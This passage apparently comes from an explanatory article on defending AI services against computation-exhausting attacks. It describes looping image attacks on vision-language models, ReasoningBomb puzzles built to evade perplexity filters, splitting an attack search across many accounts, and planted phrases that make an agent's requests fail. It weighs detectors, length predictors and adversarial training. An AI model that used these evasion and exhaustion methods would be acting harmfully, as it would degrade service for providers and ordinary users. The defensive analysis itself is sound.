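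Llama Guard 3 Vision and two versions of GuardReasoner-VL, which are built to detect harmful content such as violence and hate speech, rated all 50 attack samples safe or harmless. The attack can produce output with no such content, such as an endless description of a sandwich. Fu and colleagues also showed the looping answers to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now several generations old, and asked what had caused them. Both models attributed the loops to an internal fault every time, even when they could see the altered image. This matters less than the guard models' failures, because the researchers had already told the two models that the answer was abnormal, and a provider can stop a loop without knowing its cause.

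### Unusual wording and predicted length

Some text attacks use strings of words that no person would write. A filter can measure how improbable a prompt is before the main model processes it. A common measure is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ n) × Σ log pᵢ),

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If every token has a probability of one in a thousand, it is 1,000.

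The ReasoningBomb puzzles avoid this problem because Liu and colleagues penalised their puzzle-writing model for straying from natural language. They tested detectors on several kinds of prompt sent to Qwen3-32B, including AutoDoS, which uses very long prompts, and CatAttack, which adds a short distracting phrase to a question.

| Prompts | Flagged from the input | Flagged from the output |
|---|---|---|
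| Short factual questions | 0% | 0% |
| Competition mathematics | 0% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio | 100% | 0% |
| AutoDoS | 100% | 13.3% |
| CatAttack | 2.7% | 0% |
| ReasoningBomb | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Even when the detectors used both input and output, they flagged only 1.6 per cent of the ReasoningBomb prompts. They also flagged 1.1 per cent of the genuine mathematics problems, so a flag was almost no help in telling the two apart. The test covered only these detectors, one target model and text prompts, so it doesn't show whether a detector could recognise an altered image or a VLM's looping description.

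A provider could instead try to predict how long an answer will be, whatever the sender's intention. Liu and colleagues built such a predictor to train their attack. It is a small neural network that estimates the length of the reasoning from the hidden state the model produces after processing the prompt. The estimate takes about 0.2 milliseconds, while the full answers took between 23 and 191 seconds in their timing test. A provider already computes the hidden state during prefill, so the prediction would add almost no computation.

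The predictions are only moderately accurate. On new puzzles for the model used in training, they had a correlation of 0.56 with actual length and explained about 32 per cent of the variation. The predictor picked the puzzle with the longer answer from a pair 71 per cent of the time, and it did equally well on Qwen3-32B. The team left out answers that reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, which a provider most needs to predict. Even a perfect predictor would flag difficult mathematics as well as hostile inputs, so it could help a scheduler reserve memory but would be weak evidence that a user was hostile.

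### Patterns in an account's requests

An attack can be easier to recognise from many requests than from one. ChronoPatch's search can take nearly a thousand queries, all with the same question and nearly the same picture. A provider could compare the pictures an account sends and investigate when small changes are followed by longer and longer answers. Similarity alone isn't enough to identify an attack, because a fixed security camera also sends hundreds of similar pictures.

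An attacker can hide the search for a harmful picture by dividing it among a hundred accounts, with about ten queries each, or by computing the picture on a private copy of an open model. A service can still notice when many accounts send the same finished picture. Attackers who use text can avoid this by varying their prompts. Liu and colleagues' puzzle-writing model produced almost identical puzzles when variety was not rewarded, with an average similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. Rewarding variety lowered the similarity to 0.54.

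Monitoring also comes too late for the first heavy request from each new account, as with the PD3F scheduler.

### Training the model to resist

In adversarial training, developers create attack inputs and train the model to handle them normally, so the defence doesn't need a signal to detect them while the service is running. Gu and colleagues' survey gives two examples from other kinds of model. One object detector under attack processed 13 pictures a second before this training and 43 afterwards. The training also restored the normal amount of computation in a text classifier that can stop early when it is confident, but reduced its accuracy on ordinary text by 8 to 18 percentage points.

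Neither result shows how well the method would work on a VLM. At RECITE's speed of 15 to 61 seconds per picture, one machine could make 10,000 training pictures in about two to seven days. But old pictures become less useful as the model changes, so developers have to keep making new ones. A model trained against loops might also still respond to a readable puzzle, and training that favours early endings could shorten answers that ought to be long.

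### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90 per cent of hostile requests but wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Among a million requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 hostile ones and flag 9,999 ordinary ones, or about 111 false alarms for each hostile request caught.

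In general, the number of ordinary requests flagged for each hostile one caught is

(false-alarm rate × ordinary requests) ÷ (detection rate × hostile requests).

The table applies this to the example and to Fu and colleagues' hidden-state monitor at N = 3.

| Share of requests that are hostile | Example detector (90% caught, 1% false alarms) | Hidden-state monitor (38% caught, 4% false alarms) |
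|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 111 | 1,053 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 105 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Refusing every flagged request would not be worthwhile at the lowest rate of hostile requests. If each hostile request takes 50 times the usual work, together they add only about 0.5 per cent to the load. The provider would refuse 1 per cent of its ordinary requests to prevent, at most, that increase.

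The same detector is much more useful during a concentrated attack. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, hostile prompts made up 10 per cent of requests but took 64.3 per cent of the computing time, and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the server completed. A detector that caught 90 per cent of those prompts before decoding would free up to about 58 per cent of the computing time, with one false alarm for every ten attacks caught. The detectors they tested had far lower detection rates.

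A provider can't solve the problem just by making the detector more sensitive, because that can worsen results on harmless inputs. TrackShield, the defence for object-tracking software, combines its fixed limits with an alarm that removes suspected false objects. On unattacked video, a cautious setting lowered the standard tracking score by about one point, but the most aggressive setting lowered it from 57 to 15.

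### Responses that tolerate false alarms

A provider can still use a detector with many false alarms to decide which requests wait when a server is busy. The GateDrain simulation gives a rough idea of how much lower priority delays responses, although it sorted users by whether they had logged in, not with a detector. With its three main controls running and no attack under way, the 99th-percentile response time for users with lower priority was 260 milliseconds, compared with 166 without the controls. Most people would rather wait another tenth of a second than have their request refused. The delay can become much longer during an attack, so the provider should also limit how long a flagged request can wait.

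The provider could also give flagged requests a lower output cap. If the usual cap is 8,000 tokens and flagged requests get 1,000, an attack that would have filled the usual cap takes one-eighth as many decoding steps. A wrongly flagged user who wants a short caption is unaffected, and one who needs a long answer can ask the model to continue or log in to get the usual cap.

Mild responses also give attackers less reason to set off alarms on purpose. Gu and colleagues warn in their survey that an attacker can exploit a safety system that refuses uncertain inputs by making it refuse repeatedly. If a suspicious phrase planted in a shared document caused an agent's requests to fail, the attacker would have stopped the agent without using much computation.
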